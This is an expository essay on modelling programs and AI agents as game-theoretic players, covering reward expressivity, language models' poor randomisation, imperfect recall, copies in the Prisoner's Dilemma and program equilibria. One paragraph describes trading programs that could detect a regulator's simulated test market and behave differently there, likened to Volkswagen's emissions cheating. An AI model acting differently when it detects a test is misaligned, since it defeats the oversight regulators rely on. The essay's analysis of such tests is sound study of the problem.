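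Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a given environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can specify any set of deterministic behaviours. Bowling and colleagues note, however, that this approach violates at least one of the conditions for a single scale.

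Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider agents that have several rewards and a rule for ranking behaviours by their expected totals. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes strict priorities, maximising the lowest total, and maximising one total while keeping another above a minimum. The result applies when the reward must rank every behaviour correctly. If it only has to make one behaviour the best, a suitable reward exists whenever that behaviour is deterministic and depends only on the current state. A game theorist usually needs to know more than which behaviour is best, because the other players can prevent the agent's favourite outcome.

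Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the reward hypothesis assumes. The agent's preferences over histories, which are records of everything it has observed and done, have to meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth one. Take two histories and add the same first step to both. The extra step may weaken the agent's preference between them by some factor γ from 0 to 1, but it can't reverse it. The value of a history *h* with an extra first step is then

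*u*(step, then *h*) = *r*(step) + γ(step) × *u*(*h*).

The robot with the two buttons breaks the fifth condition. After pressing button 1 it should press button 2, and after pressing button 2 it should press button 1, so at least one of these first presses must reverse the robot's preference about what comes next.

A payoff function in a game doesn't need the fifth condition, because it can assign a number to a whole history. The robot's payoff can be 1 if it pressed different buttons and 0 if it didn't. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough even for step-by-step rewards, if each reward may depend on the entire past. The reward for a step is then the amount by which that step changes the value of the history so far. A modeller who sees a proof that no reward can express a task should therefore check whether the proof only covers rewards that can't depend on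 earlier steps. Strict priorities and limits on averages are harder to handle because they violate the first four conditions.

### Caring about more than outcomes

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you feel ill, you are acting from sympathy, and a payoff function can include your distress. If you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, even though it doesn't make you feel worse off, you are acting from commitment, and may knowingly choose an option that is worse for you. Sen objected that economists used a single ranking to describe a person's interests, welfare and choices, even though these can differ.

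Sen later described a choice that seems to fit no ranking of the options. A polite guest takes nothing from a fruit bowl that holds one apple, to avoid taking the last one, but takes an apple if the bowl holds two. The guest's preference between an apple and nothing reverses, although an apple tastes the same in both cases.

Designers can build something like commitment into a program. To keep a company's sales agent honest, they might subtract 1,000 from its payoff for every lie the company's agents tell, or they might remove false statements from its options before it chooses. Both designs keep the agent honest when a lie would gain 50. With the penalty, however, the agent lies when a lie would gain 5,000, and it also tells one lie to prevent two by the company's other agents. With false statements removed, it doesn't lie in either case. A modeller can represent the second agent with an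 ordinary payoff function and a shorter list of actions.

Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards usually can't express what they call modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could have done as well as on what happened. For example, a robot might be told that it should always be able to return to its starting point. Two robots might follow the same route and deliver the same parcel, but if a door locked behind one of them, only the other followed the instruction. A designer who knows the building can penalise each dead end, but must rewrite the penalties whenever a lock changes.

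In a psychological game, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989, payoffs also depend on what the players believe. For example, a taxi passenger who can give a $5 tip or nothing might feel guilty about disappointing the driver. If the passenger thinks the driver expects the tip with probability *p*, giving nothing causes guilt worth $10 × *p*, so the passenger tips if *p* is above one half. Expectations have to be correct in equilibrium, so tipping is an equilibrium if the driver expects a tip, and giving nothing is an equilibrium if the driver expects nothing. Although only the passenger chooses, each choice is strictly better than the other given the matching expectation. A payoff table can't produce both results because it has one fixed payoff for giving nothing, while here that payoff ranges from 0 to −10 depending on *p*.

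It is easier to trace how a program's payoff depends on beliefs than how a person's guilt does. Suppose a taxi app dispatches cars to maximise customer ratings, and customers rate a six-minute wait poorly if they expected three minutes. If they expected three because of an estimate on the screen, the modeller can include the estimate in the outcome and use an ordinary payoff function. If customers base their expectations on how the app usually behaves, the app's payoff depends on its own strategy, as in a psychological game.

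### Choosing by a rule other than maximisation

In the Hi-Lo game, two players want exactly the same thing but can't communicate:

| | Player 2 chooses Hi | Player 2 chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has an equilibrium in which both players choose Hi and another in which both choose Lo. *Team Reasoning* gives a third, in which each player chooses Hi with probability 1/3. A player who reasons by best response should choose Hi if the probability that the partner will choose it is above 1/3. To estimate that probability, the player must work out what the partner expects, which depends on what the partner thinks the player expects, and so on. This reasoning never singles out Hi, but the economist Michael Bacharach observed that people almost always choose it.

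Gold and Colman (2018) argue in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that standard game theory can't explain this choice. Making the players unselfish doesn't help, because if each also counts the partner's payoff, the 2s become 4s and the 1s become 2s, and both choosing Lo is still an equilibrium.

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden proposed that people sometimes ask what "we" should do. In this team reasoning, a person finds the combination of choices that is best for the group and then does their own part. Gold and Colman conclude that choosing Hi in the Hi-Lo game is rational for a player who identifies with the group. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, team members who want the highest total payoff cooperate.

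Bacharach also allowed for groups in which only some people reason this way. Suppose each player is a team reasoner with probability *w* and otherwise chooses Lo out of habit. If team reasoners choose Hi, each player's expected payoff is 2*w*² + (1 − *w*)², compared with 1 if everybody chooses Lo, so Hi is the better plan for the team only when *w* is above two-thirds. This version still has a payoff function, but it belongs to the group. In Sugden's *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (2014), team members instead pursue their common interests without maximising a shared utility function, and they can coordinate by following existing practices.

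People may also choose Hi for a simpler reason. If they expect the partner to choose at random, Hi earns 1 on average and Lo earns 0.5. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by making a player lose 3 for choosing Hi alone. Against a random partner, Hi then averages −0.5 and Lo averages 0.5, but the team still does best if both players choose Hi.

An experimenter can read a program's decision rule. In the Hi-Lo game, two programs that always best-respond to each other's last move will choose Lo forever if they both start there. A program that searches the whole table for the highest total payoff and plays its own part chooses Hi at once. This method is risky unless the partner uses it too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program using it cooperates and gets 0 against one that best-responds.

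Game theorists can build choice rules other than maximizing a payoff into their models. In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) describe each player by a selection function instead of a payoff function. Once the others have chosen, each of the player's moves leads to some outcome. The selection function takes these moves and outcomes and returns the moves that the player finds acceptable. For an ordinary player, these are the moves with the highest payoff (arg max). For others, the function can follow any rule, and *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) describes it as defining what the player considers rational. In an equilibrium, each player's move is among those their selection function returns, given the moves of the others. In *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals*, Hedges (2013) extended Nash's proof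 that finite games have mixed equilibria to games of this kind.

In an example from Hedges and colleagues, three judges vote for contestant A or B, and the majority decides. The first judge wants A to win. The other two only want to have voted for the winner, so their selection function accepts any vote that matches the result it leads to. The equilibria are the four combinations in which those two judges vote alike. B wins in two of them, although the only judge who cares which contestant wins prefers A. Hedges and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary table has the same equilibria if it gives the second and third judges 1 for voting with the majority and 0 otherwise. They object that the table hides the motive and becomes laborious to fill in for larger groups.

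Some decision rules change the predictions. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If two satisficers play the Prisoner's Dilemma and each accepts any move that earns at least 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. We could still describe them as maximisers whose payoff is 1 for anything good enough and 0 for anything else. That kind of description doesn't work for a purchasing program that accepts any supplier with an above-average score. If two suppliers score 5 and 4, the average is 4.5 and the program accepts only the first. If a third supplier scores 0, the average falls to 3 and the program accepts either of the first two. Adding a worse supplier wouldn't make a maximiser with a fixed payoff for each supplier start accepting the 4.

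A group of maximisers may not behave like a single maximiser. *Game Theory without Argmax*, a series of forum posts on selection functions, gives the example of two children, Angelica and Tommy, who each have a cookie. If only Angelica is awake, she steals Tommy's cookie. If only Tommy is awake, he causes mayhem and gets them both into trouble. If both are awake or both are asleep, each keeps one cookie. Both being awake is an equilibrium, but both being asleep isn't, because Angelica would gain by waking up. Since the two situations have the same outcome, no payoff function over outcomes can explain why the pair settles on one and not the other. A modeller may face the same problem when treating a firm with several competing agents as one player.

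### Payoffs that include everything

Defenders of the standard theory reply that payoffs already include everything the player cares about. For the economist Ken Binmore, payoffs summarise what a player would choose, so a person who knowingly cooperates with a cooperator isn't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines preferences as total comparative evaluations that take in every relevant consideration, including moral ones, and doesn't equate them with choices. On either view, Sen's guest ranks taking the last apple below taking nothing, and taking one of two apples above taking nothing. *Game Theory without Argmax* similarly observes that every choice rule depends only on outcomes if the choice itself counts as part of the outcome.

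This reply answers Sen's example better than some of the others. Adding more considerations to a payoff doesn't put them on one scale, so strict priorities and incomparable goals remain a problem. It also doesn't help the players in Hi-Lo, where the payoffs can include everything they care about and still leave two equilibria.

The reply also has the drawback that almost any behaviour will fit some payoff function. For any deterministic program, we can assign a payoff of 1 to every history in which it does what its code specifies and 0 to every other history. The program maximises this function, but we have to know what the program will do before we can write the function.

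Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) deliberately use a redescription of this kind in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a human decide. The human knows whether the plan is good but sometimes makes the wrong choice. They prove that a human who picks the better of two options with probability *p* is equivalent to a perfect maximiser who has the utility function *u* with probability *p* and −*u* otherwise.

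Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and the human chooses correctly 80% of the time. Letting the human decide is worth

½ × 0.8 × 10 − ½ × 0.2 × 10 = 3,

while carrying out the plan or switching off is worth 0 on average. The robot should therefore let the human decide, whether the human makes mistakes or really wants the opposite 20% of the time. But the two descriptions imply different things about what would happen if the human had longer to think. Extra time could reduce mistakes, but it wouldn't stop someone from choosing the worse option if they wanted it.

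We often can't tell which description of a person's decision-making is right, but a program's code may show whether it picks the highest-scoring option or stops at the first acceptable one, whether it adds up its goals or checks them in order, and what information its payoff function uses. If a pricing program has no memory and its payoff function uses only today's sales, it can't be punishing a rival for breaking a promise last week. A modeller who accepts the inputs listed in the code can't add a new motive whenever a prediction fails.

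Readable code helps less when the decision comes from a trained network. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that use a language model to answer three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Anyone can read the questions in the code, but the code contains no payoff function, and the answers come from the model. The agents may look like rational maximisers if somebody tells them to act like economists. A modeller could try to describe them with a selection function, but may need different ones for two descriptions of the same game, because a selection function takes into account only the outcome of each move and these agents also respond to how the situation is worded.

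## Modelling a player that is deterministic and can be copied

In matching pennies, two players choose Heads or Tails at the same time. One player wins $1 from the other if the choices match and loses $1 if they differ. A program that follows a fixed rule, such as alternating between Heads and Tails, loses every round to an opponent that has worked out the rule. A player that chooses at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. The game's only equilibrium is for both players to do this.

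A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and so does every copy of it. Nobody can duplicate a person or predict one so exactly. Anyone modelling such a program as a player therefore has to settle what it means for the program to choose at random, play against its own copy, or act differently from how its code makes it act.

### What a mixed strategy means for a program

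A program can draw real randomness from a physical source, such as electrical noise. Even an opponent who knows all of its code may then be unable to predict its next choice.

Most programs instead use a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. An opponent who knows both the code and the seed can compute every choice in advance, while one who knows only the code can tell only that Heads and Tails are equally likely. If the seed is short, the opponent can work it out by watching the game. A 10-bit seed allows only 1,024 possible sequences, and each round rules out about half of those that remain, so after about ten rounds the opponent can predict the rest. With a 256-bit seed and a well-designed generator, there are far too many sequences to check.

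Copies of a player need separate random seeds. If the same program plays both sides of matching pennies with the same seed, and turns each random bit into Heads or Tails in the same way, the two choices always agree and the matcher wins every round.

A mixed strategy can also describe players that don't randomise at all. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) treat each player as picking a definite action, and interpret the probabilities as the other player's beliefs about it. They prove that in a two-player game these beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if both players know each other's payoff functions and beliefs, and know that both maximise expected payoff. To see why, suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 might choose Heads. Player 2 knows player 1's payoffs and beliefs, and knows that player 1 maximises, so Heads must be a best response to player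 1's beliefs. The same is true of every action that either player thinks the other might choose, which is what a mixed equilibrium requires. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the players started from the same probabilities and that their beliefs are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on).

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 where such uncertainty might come from. Suppose each program in matching pennies gets a small private bonus for choosing Heads, equally likely to be anything from −1 cent to 1 cent. Each program chooses Heads exactly when its bonus is positive. Its opponent can't see the bonus and expects Heads half the time, so the opponent's best choice depends only on its own bonus. Neither program randomises, and each strictly prefers its choice unless its bonus is exactly zero. For a patrol robot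 choosing between two routes, the bonus could come from a slight headwind on one of them.

The handbook chapter *Epistemic Game Theory* objects that the assumptions about knowledge behind results like Aumann and Brandenburger's are "often very strong", and suggests that learning may justify Nash equilibrium better. Programs meet some of these assumptions easily, since an owner can publish a program's payoff function. But publishing a deterministic program together with its inputs removes the uncertainty about its choice that the interpretation relies on. In matching pennies, two maximisers can't both be certain of each other's choice, because one of them would then do better by switching.

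### How well language models randomise

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a pseudorandom generator usually picks one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the output as a random sample until someone fixes the generator's state. The output is then a deterministic function of its inputs, provided that the model, the prompt and the hardware's arithmetic also stay the same.

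However, the token probabilities rarely match those a game calls for. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three smaller ones with public weights. When they reasoned before answering, they nearly always chose the more likely letter. Two of the smaller models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, did so in all 3,840 of their replies where the letters had unequal probabilities.

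The models produced different patterns when they were shown their earlier choices. When asked for an even split over ten decisions, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences. A fair coin lands heads exactly five times in ten flips only about a quarter of the time. Five of the six models switched letters from one decision to the next at least 80% of the time, so an opponent could usually have guessed the next letter.

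Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what perfect randomising would produce in samples of that size.

The tool helped less when the models had to choose the probabilities themselves. In Foster's version of matching pennies, one of the matcher's two actions can win a prize up to eight times the base prize. The matcher should still choose that action half the time, because its probabilities have to keep the opponent indifferent and the opponent's prizes haven't changed. Without the tool, the reasoning models chose it at least 95% of the time when the prize was largest. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of people also chose it. In many replies, the models computed the equilibrium correctly and then settled on one action, which Gemma 4 explained in one reply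 with "since I have to pick one".

On Aumann and Brandenburger's interpretation, a fixed choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because both actions have the same payoff in equilibrium and the choice does no harm if the opponent can't guess it. But an opponent can learn how a public model tends to choose by asking it the same question many times. Foster estimates that even with the tool available, such an opponent would earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7% of its decisions when the large prize was at stake. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it in most of theirs, and Foster found no clear gain for an opponent against either.

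*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found the same pattern in older models. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, hardly changed this in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training may be partly responsible. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions sample worse than their base models, and that the gap widens with each stage of training. The same models can describe the distribution accurately in a single answer, so a model may state the right equilibrium but fail to play it.

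A model can do better without a tool by using arithmetic to make the choice. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string first and compute the choice from it. To pick one of three options, a model can add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by three and use the remainder. Misaki and Akiba prove that moderate biases in the characters matter less as the string gets longer. When DeepSeek-R1 had to choose between two options with unequal probabilities, the method cut one measure of its error by 98%.

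Results also depend on the details of the request. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), some models tossed a nearly fair virtual coin in one language and a heavily biased one in another. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tests whether models decide to randomise, separately from whether they can. Stronger models were more likely to randomise when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, but they stopped when they met weaker opponents with exploitable patterns.

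A model's outputs can vary even at a temperature of 0, when it always picks the most probable token instead of sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model answered a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can change the result slightly, sometimes enough to change the most probable token. When the researchers made the order independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a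 separate speed test.

A modeller can treat this variation as a chance event outside the player's control. It isn't a mixed strategy, because its probabilities depend on how busy the server is and nobody chose them to suit the game.

### The absent-minded driver

Randomness can help an agent even when it has no opponent. In an example by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, at the second 4, and driving past both 1. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes this absent-mindedness, in which an agent doesn't know whether it has already made the decision, from ordinary forgetfulness, in which it may forget what it chose.

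A deterministic driver does the same thing at both exits, so it gets 0 if its rule is to leave and 1 if its rule is to continue. If it continues with probability *p* at each exit, its average payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. To achieve this, the driver has to make a new random draw at each exit. If wiping a program's memory also resets its pseudorandom generator to the same state, the program draws the same number both times and its payoff can't average more than 1.

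The plan looks less secure once the driver reaches an exit and asks which one it is. Over many trips at *p* = 2/3, the driver reaches the second exit twice for every three times it reaches the first, so it should think it is at the first with probability 3/5. Suppose it now picks a new probability *q* for every exit from here on. It expects

(3/5)(4*q* − 3*q*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*q*),

which is highest at *q* = 1/3. But a driver that always used 1/3 would average only 1.

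Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in 1997 that a driver at one exit controls only the decision there. If it continues, it gets 2 on average if it is at the first exit (because it will follow the plan at the second) and 1 if it is at the second, so it expects 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. If it leaves, it expects 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. It therefore has no reason to abandon the plan. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this test, in which the agent changes one decision and holds the rest fixed, to look for good strategies in problems too large to solve exactly.

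People seldom forget in this way, but designers can make software that does. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a medical program that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learned about anyone unsuitable. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) considers a buyer who wants to inspect secret information before paying for it. The seller would normally refuse, because a buyer who has seen the secret no longer needs to buy it. An AI buyer could run on secure hardware that proves to the seller that the buyer will forget the secret unless it pays.

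An agent that can't tell a test from reality is in a similar position to the driver. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator that places copies of trading programs in a simulated market and fines them real money for using a harmful strategy. If the strategy earns $100 per real use and the fine is $1,000, a program that can't tell the markets apart loses money with the strategy if there is more than one simulated use for every ten real ones. The test fails if the program can detect the simulation. Tewolde and colleagues point out that Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests.

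Another player can run the simulation too. In the trust game, player 1 can give player 2 $10, which the experimenter triples, and player 2 can return any part of the $30. Player 2 has no reason to return anything, so player 1 has no reason to give. Suppose player 2 is a deterministic program, and player 1 simulates it with probability *s* before deciding. Player 1 gives the $10 if it doesn't run the simulation or if the simulated program returns $15. A program that returns $15 always ends up with $15. One that keeps everything gets $30 only when player 1 hasn't simulated it, an average of $30(1 − *s*), so returning $15 is better if *s* is above one half. The program can't return the money in simulations and keep it in reality, because it gets the same input in both.

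### Two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same input must make the same choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, they either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. The copies can choose differently, so that one gets 4 and the other gets 0, if they have separate random seeds or if their inputs identify one as player 1 and the other as player 2.

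Making the same choice is sometimes a problem. If two identical delivery robots reach a narrow door together and follow the same deterministic rule, they either both wait or both go and get stuck. If each robot instead uses its own random seed to go with probability one half, there is a one-half chance that exactly one of them goes.

Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. An agent that learns it has cooperated can infer that its copy has too, so cooperation is worth 3 and defection 1. The argument also works for inexact copies. If the partner makes the same choice with probability *r*, cooperating is worth 3*r* and defecting is worth *r* + 4(1 − *r*) = 4 − 3*r*, so cooperation is better when *r* is above two-thirds.

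Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes. The copies run separately, and neither affects the other. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does.

A defender of evidential decision theory can point out that copies following its advice get higher payoffs. A causal decision theorist can reply that the comparison is unfair, because the agent that got 3 had a cooperative partner and would have got 4 by defecting. But an exact copy could not have got 4 by defecting, because its partner would have defected too.

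Causal decision theorists also object that a choice can be evidence of something without influencing it. Suppose a sensor fault makes a robot brake hard and also drains its battery. Hard braking is then evidence that the battery is draining, but the robot can't save power by not braking. Evidential decision theorists reply that a robot that has already found the fault learns nothing more about its battery from braking. This reply doesn't undermine the case for cooperating with a copy, because a program that has read its own code still has to run it to find out what it will do.

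The two theories agree more about what an owner should do. If one owner runs both copies, changing the program changes both choices, so even a strict causal reasoner would write a program that cooperates. If each copy has a different owner, either owner can replace its copy with a defector and get 4 instead of 3. The programs can prevent this if they check each other's code before they act.

The way a learning program explores can determine whether it acts causally or evidentially, even if it has no explicit decision theory. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, a common form of Q-learning tends to behave causally, while some other learning methods lead to evidential behaviour. Suppose two copies of a program usually defect, but each cooperates at random in 1% of rounds. If their random seeds are separate, cooperation earns 0.03 on average and defection 1.03, so both learn to defect. If they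 share a seed, they cooperate in the same rounds, so cooperation earns 3 and defection 1, and the same algorithm learns to cooperate.

The choice of decision theory also affects how an agent should reason about where it is. In another of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples, a car's AI wakes up only when a serious problem occurs, and afterwards keeps no record of it. Half of all drivers are good and have one such problem, and the other half are bad and have two. So-called halfers say that when the AI wakes up, the probability that its driver is good is one half, because that is the share of good drivers. Thirders say it is one third, because 100 good and 100 bad drivers produce 300 awakenings, of which only 100 involve good drivers.

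Suppose that each time it wakes up, the AI can make a bet that wins $3 if the driver is good and loses $2 if the driver is bad. An AI that always bets wins $3 once with a good driver and loses $2 twice with a bad one. It loses 50 cents on average, so it should refuse the bet. A thirder who reasons causally values the bet at 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2, or about −33 cents, and refuses. A halfer who reasons causally values it at 50 cents and wrongly accepts. A halfer who reasons evidentially counts both losses with a bad driver, gets 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 4 = −50 cents, and refuses. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that, to a first approximation, thirders decide well with causal decision theory and halfers with evidential decision theory. Betting results therefore can't establish which probability is correct unless people first agree on a decision theory.

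### What it means to act otherwise

To check whether an action is a best response, a modeller compares its payoff with what the player would have got by acting otherwise. A deterministic program with a given input could not have acted otherwise, so the modeller has to specify whether the alternative changes one decision or the whole program. The two can give different answers. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes how a causal reasoner would treat an absent-minded driver whose rule is always to leave at the next exit. Such a driver can only be at the first exit, so if only that decision changed, it would continue, leave at the second exit and get 4. No deterministic program can do this, because it has to treat both exits alike.

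The same difficulty arises when players move in turn. Suppose A and B alternately choose whether to stop or pass, with A moving first. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B stops at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A stops at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At move 3, A prefers 3 to 2 and stops. B expects this and prefers 2 to 1, so B stops at move 2. A therefore stops at move 1 and gets 1, although both players would do better if they both passed at their first moves.

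B's part in this argument is strange because B moves only if A has passed, which the argument says a rational A never does. In 1995 Aumann proved that players reach the backward-induction outcome if it is common knowledge that each would choose rationally at every point, including points that play never reaches. Ken Binmore objected that this leaves out what B should conclude if A does pass. Philip Reny showed that in many such games the players can't keep a shared belief in one another's rationality at every point. If B thinks that A will pass again with probability *x*, passing is worth 4*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 3*x* to B, so B should pass when *x* is above one third. A rational A might then pass at the start to make B think that A is likely enough to pass again.

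If A is a program written to stop but it passes, the cause may be a momentary hardware fault, in which case A will probably stop at move 3 and B should stop now. Or A's owner may have installed a program that always passes, in which case B should pass. The payoffs don't determine which cause is more likely, so a modeller has to add an assumption about that.

A program that reasons about its own code can run into this problem without an opponent. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and searches for proofs of what it will get if it takes each bill, then takes the one with the higher proven value. In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, and this can lead the agent to take the $5:

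1. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 bill, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 bill, it gets $0".
2. If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5 bill. The first half of S is then true, and so is the second, because the agent doesn't take the $10 bill.
3. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that S is true if S has a proof.
4. By a result called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So a proof of S exists, and if the agent finds it first, it takes the $5 bill.

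Every step is valid, and S is true. The mistake is to use a logical "if" to answer a question about what would happen. One remedy is a rule that makes the agent take any action it proves it won't take. If its proof system is consistent, the agent then never finds such a proof, and the argument for S fails at step 2. Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally pick each bill at random, so that both actions occur. This works for the two bills because the value of each doesn't depend on why the agent took it. It works less well when the result does depend on why the agent acted, as with the two learning copies, where the value of cooperating at random depended on whether they shared a seed.

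## Modelling players that can read each other's code

When two owners run identical programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each can gain by replacing their copy with a program that defects. That gain disappears if the other program can read the replacement and defect in response. Game theorists study this possibility with program games, in which each owner submits a program, and each program receives the text of the others before it acts. The programs' actions determine the owners' payoffs.

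### Cooperating only with an exact copy

A simple program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two owners who both submit CliqueBot get 3 each. If one of them submits a different program instead, CliqueBot defects against it and that owner gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), R. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, before Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) developed general theories of such games.

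Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* traces the idea of players reading each other's code to von Neumann's early work on computers, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The argument holds under causal as well as evidential decision theory, because an owner's choice of program affects what the other program reads and therefore what it does.

CliqueBot is fragile. If one owner's version contains an extra comment, the two programs defect against each other. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium of the program game, because no program earns more than 1 against a program that always defects.

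Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. His folk theorem (economists' name for a family of similar results about repeated games) shows that a combination of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach it by choosing independently, at random if necessary, and each player must get at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. The proof uses a program that specifies what each player should do and how the others should punish any player whose program differs.

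In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. If player 1 cooperates with probability *x* and player 2 with probability *y*, their expected payoffs are

1 − *x* + 3*y* and 1 − *y* + 3*x*.

Suppose player 1 cooperates half the time and player 2 always does. They get 3.5 and 1.5, both more than 1, so a program equilibrium with these payoffs exists.

### Cooperating on proof

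In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a more robust program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The other program's exact code doesn't matter as long as FairBot can prove what it will do. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

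It is harder to see what two FairBots do. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% predicted that the search would fail and the program would defect. In fact both programs cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, which also explains why a program that reasons about its own code can take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill:

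1. If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each will find it and cooperate.
2. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if such a proof exists, both programs cooperate.
3. By Löb's theorem, a proof that both cooperate therefore exists.
4. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The theorem avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The system can then prove that it has one, and combining this with the sentence itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. This conclusion is the sentence itself, so the system has proved the sentence, and both programs cooperate.

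A real program can't search forever. Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds if FairBot checks only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is large enough. Checking all possible texts in alphabetical order would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues point out that two programs that check the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

Critch and colleagues also study FairBot's mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. The same argument, with cooperation and defection swapped, shows that two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot because it never defects against a program that cooperates. Critch and colleagues suggest that this could also happen to institutions. Two companies that cooperate only because neither knows enough to predict defection might stop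 cooperating once they show each other their internal rules.

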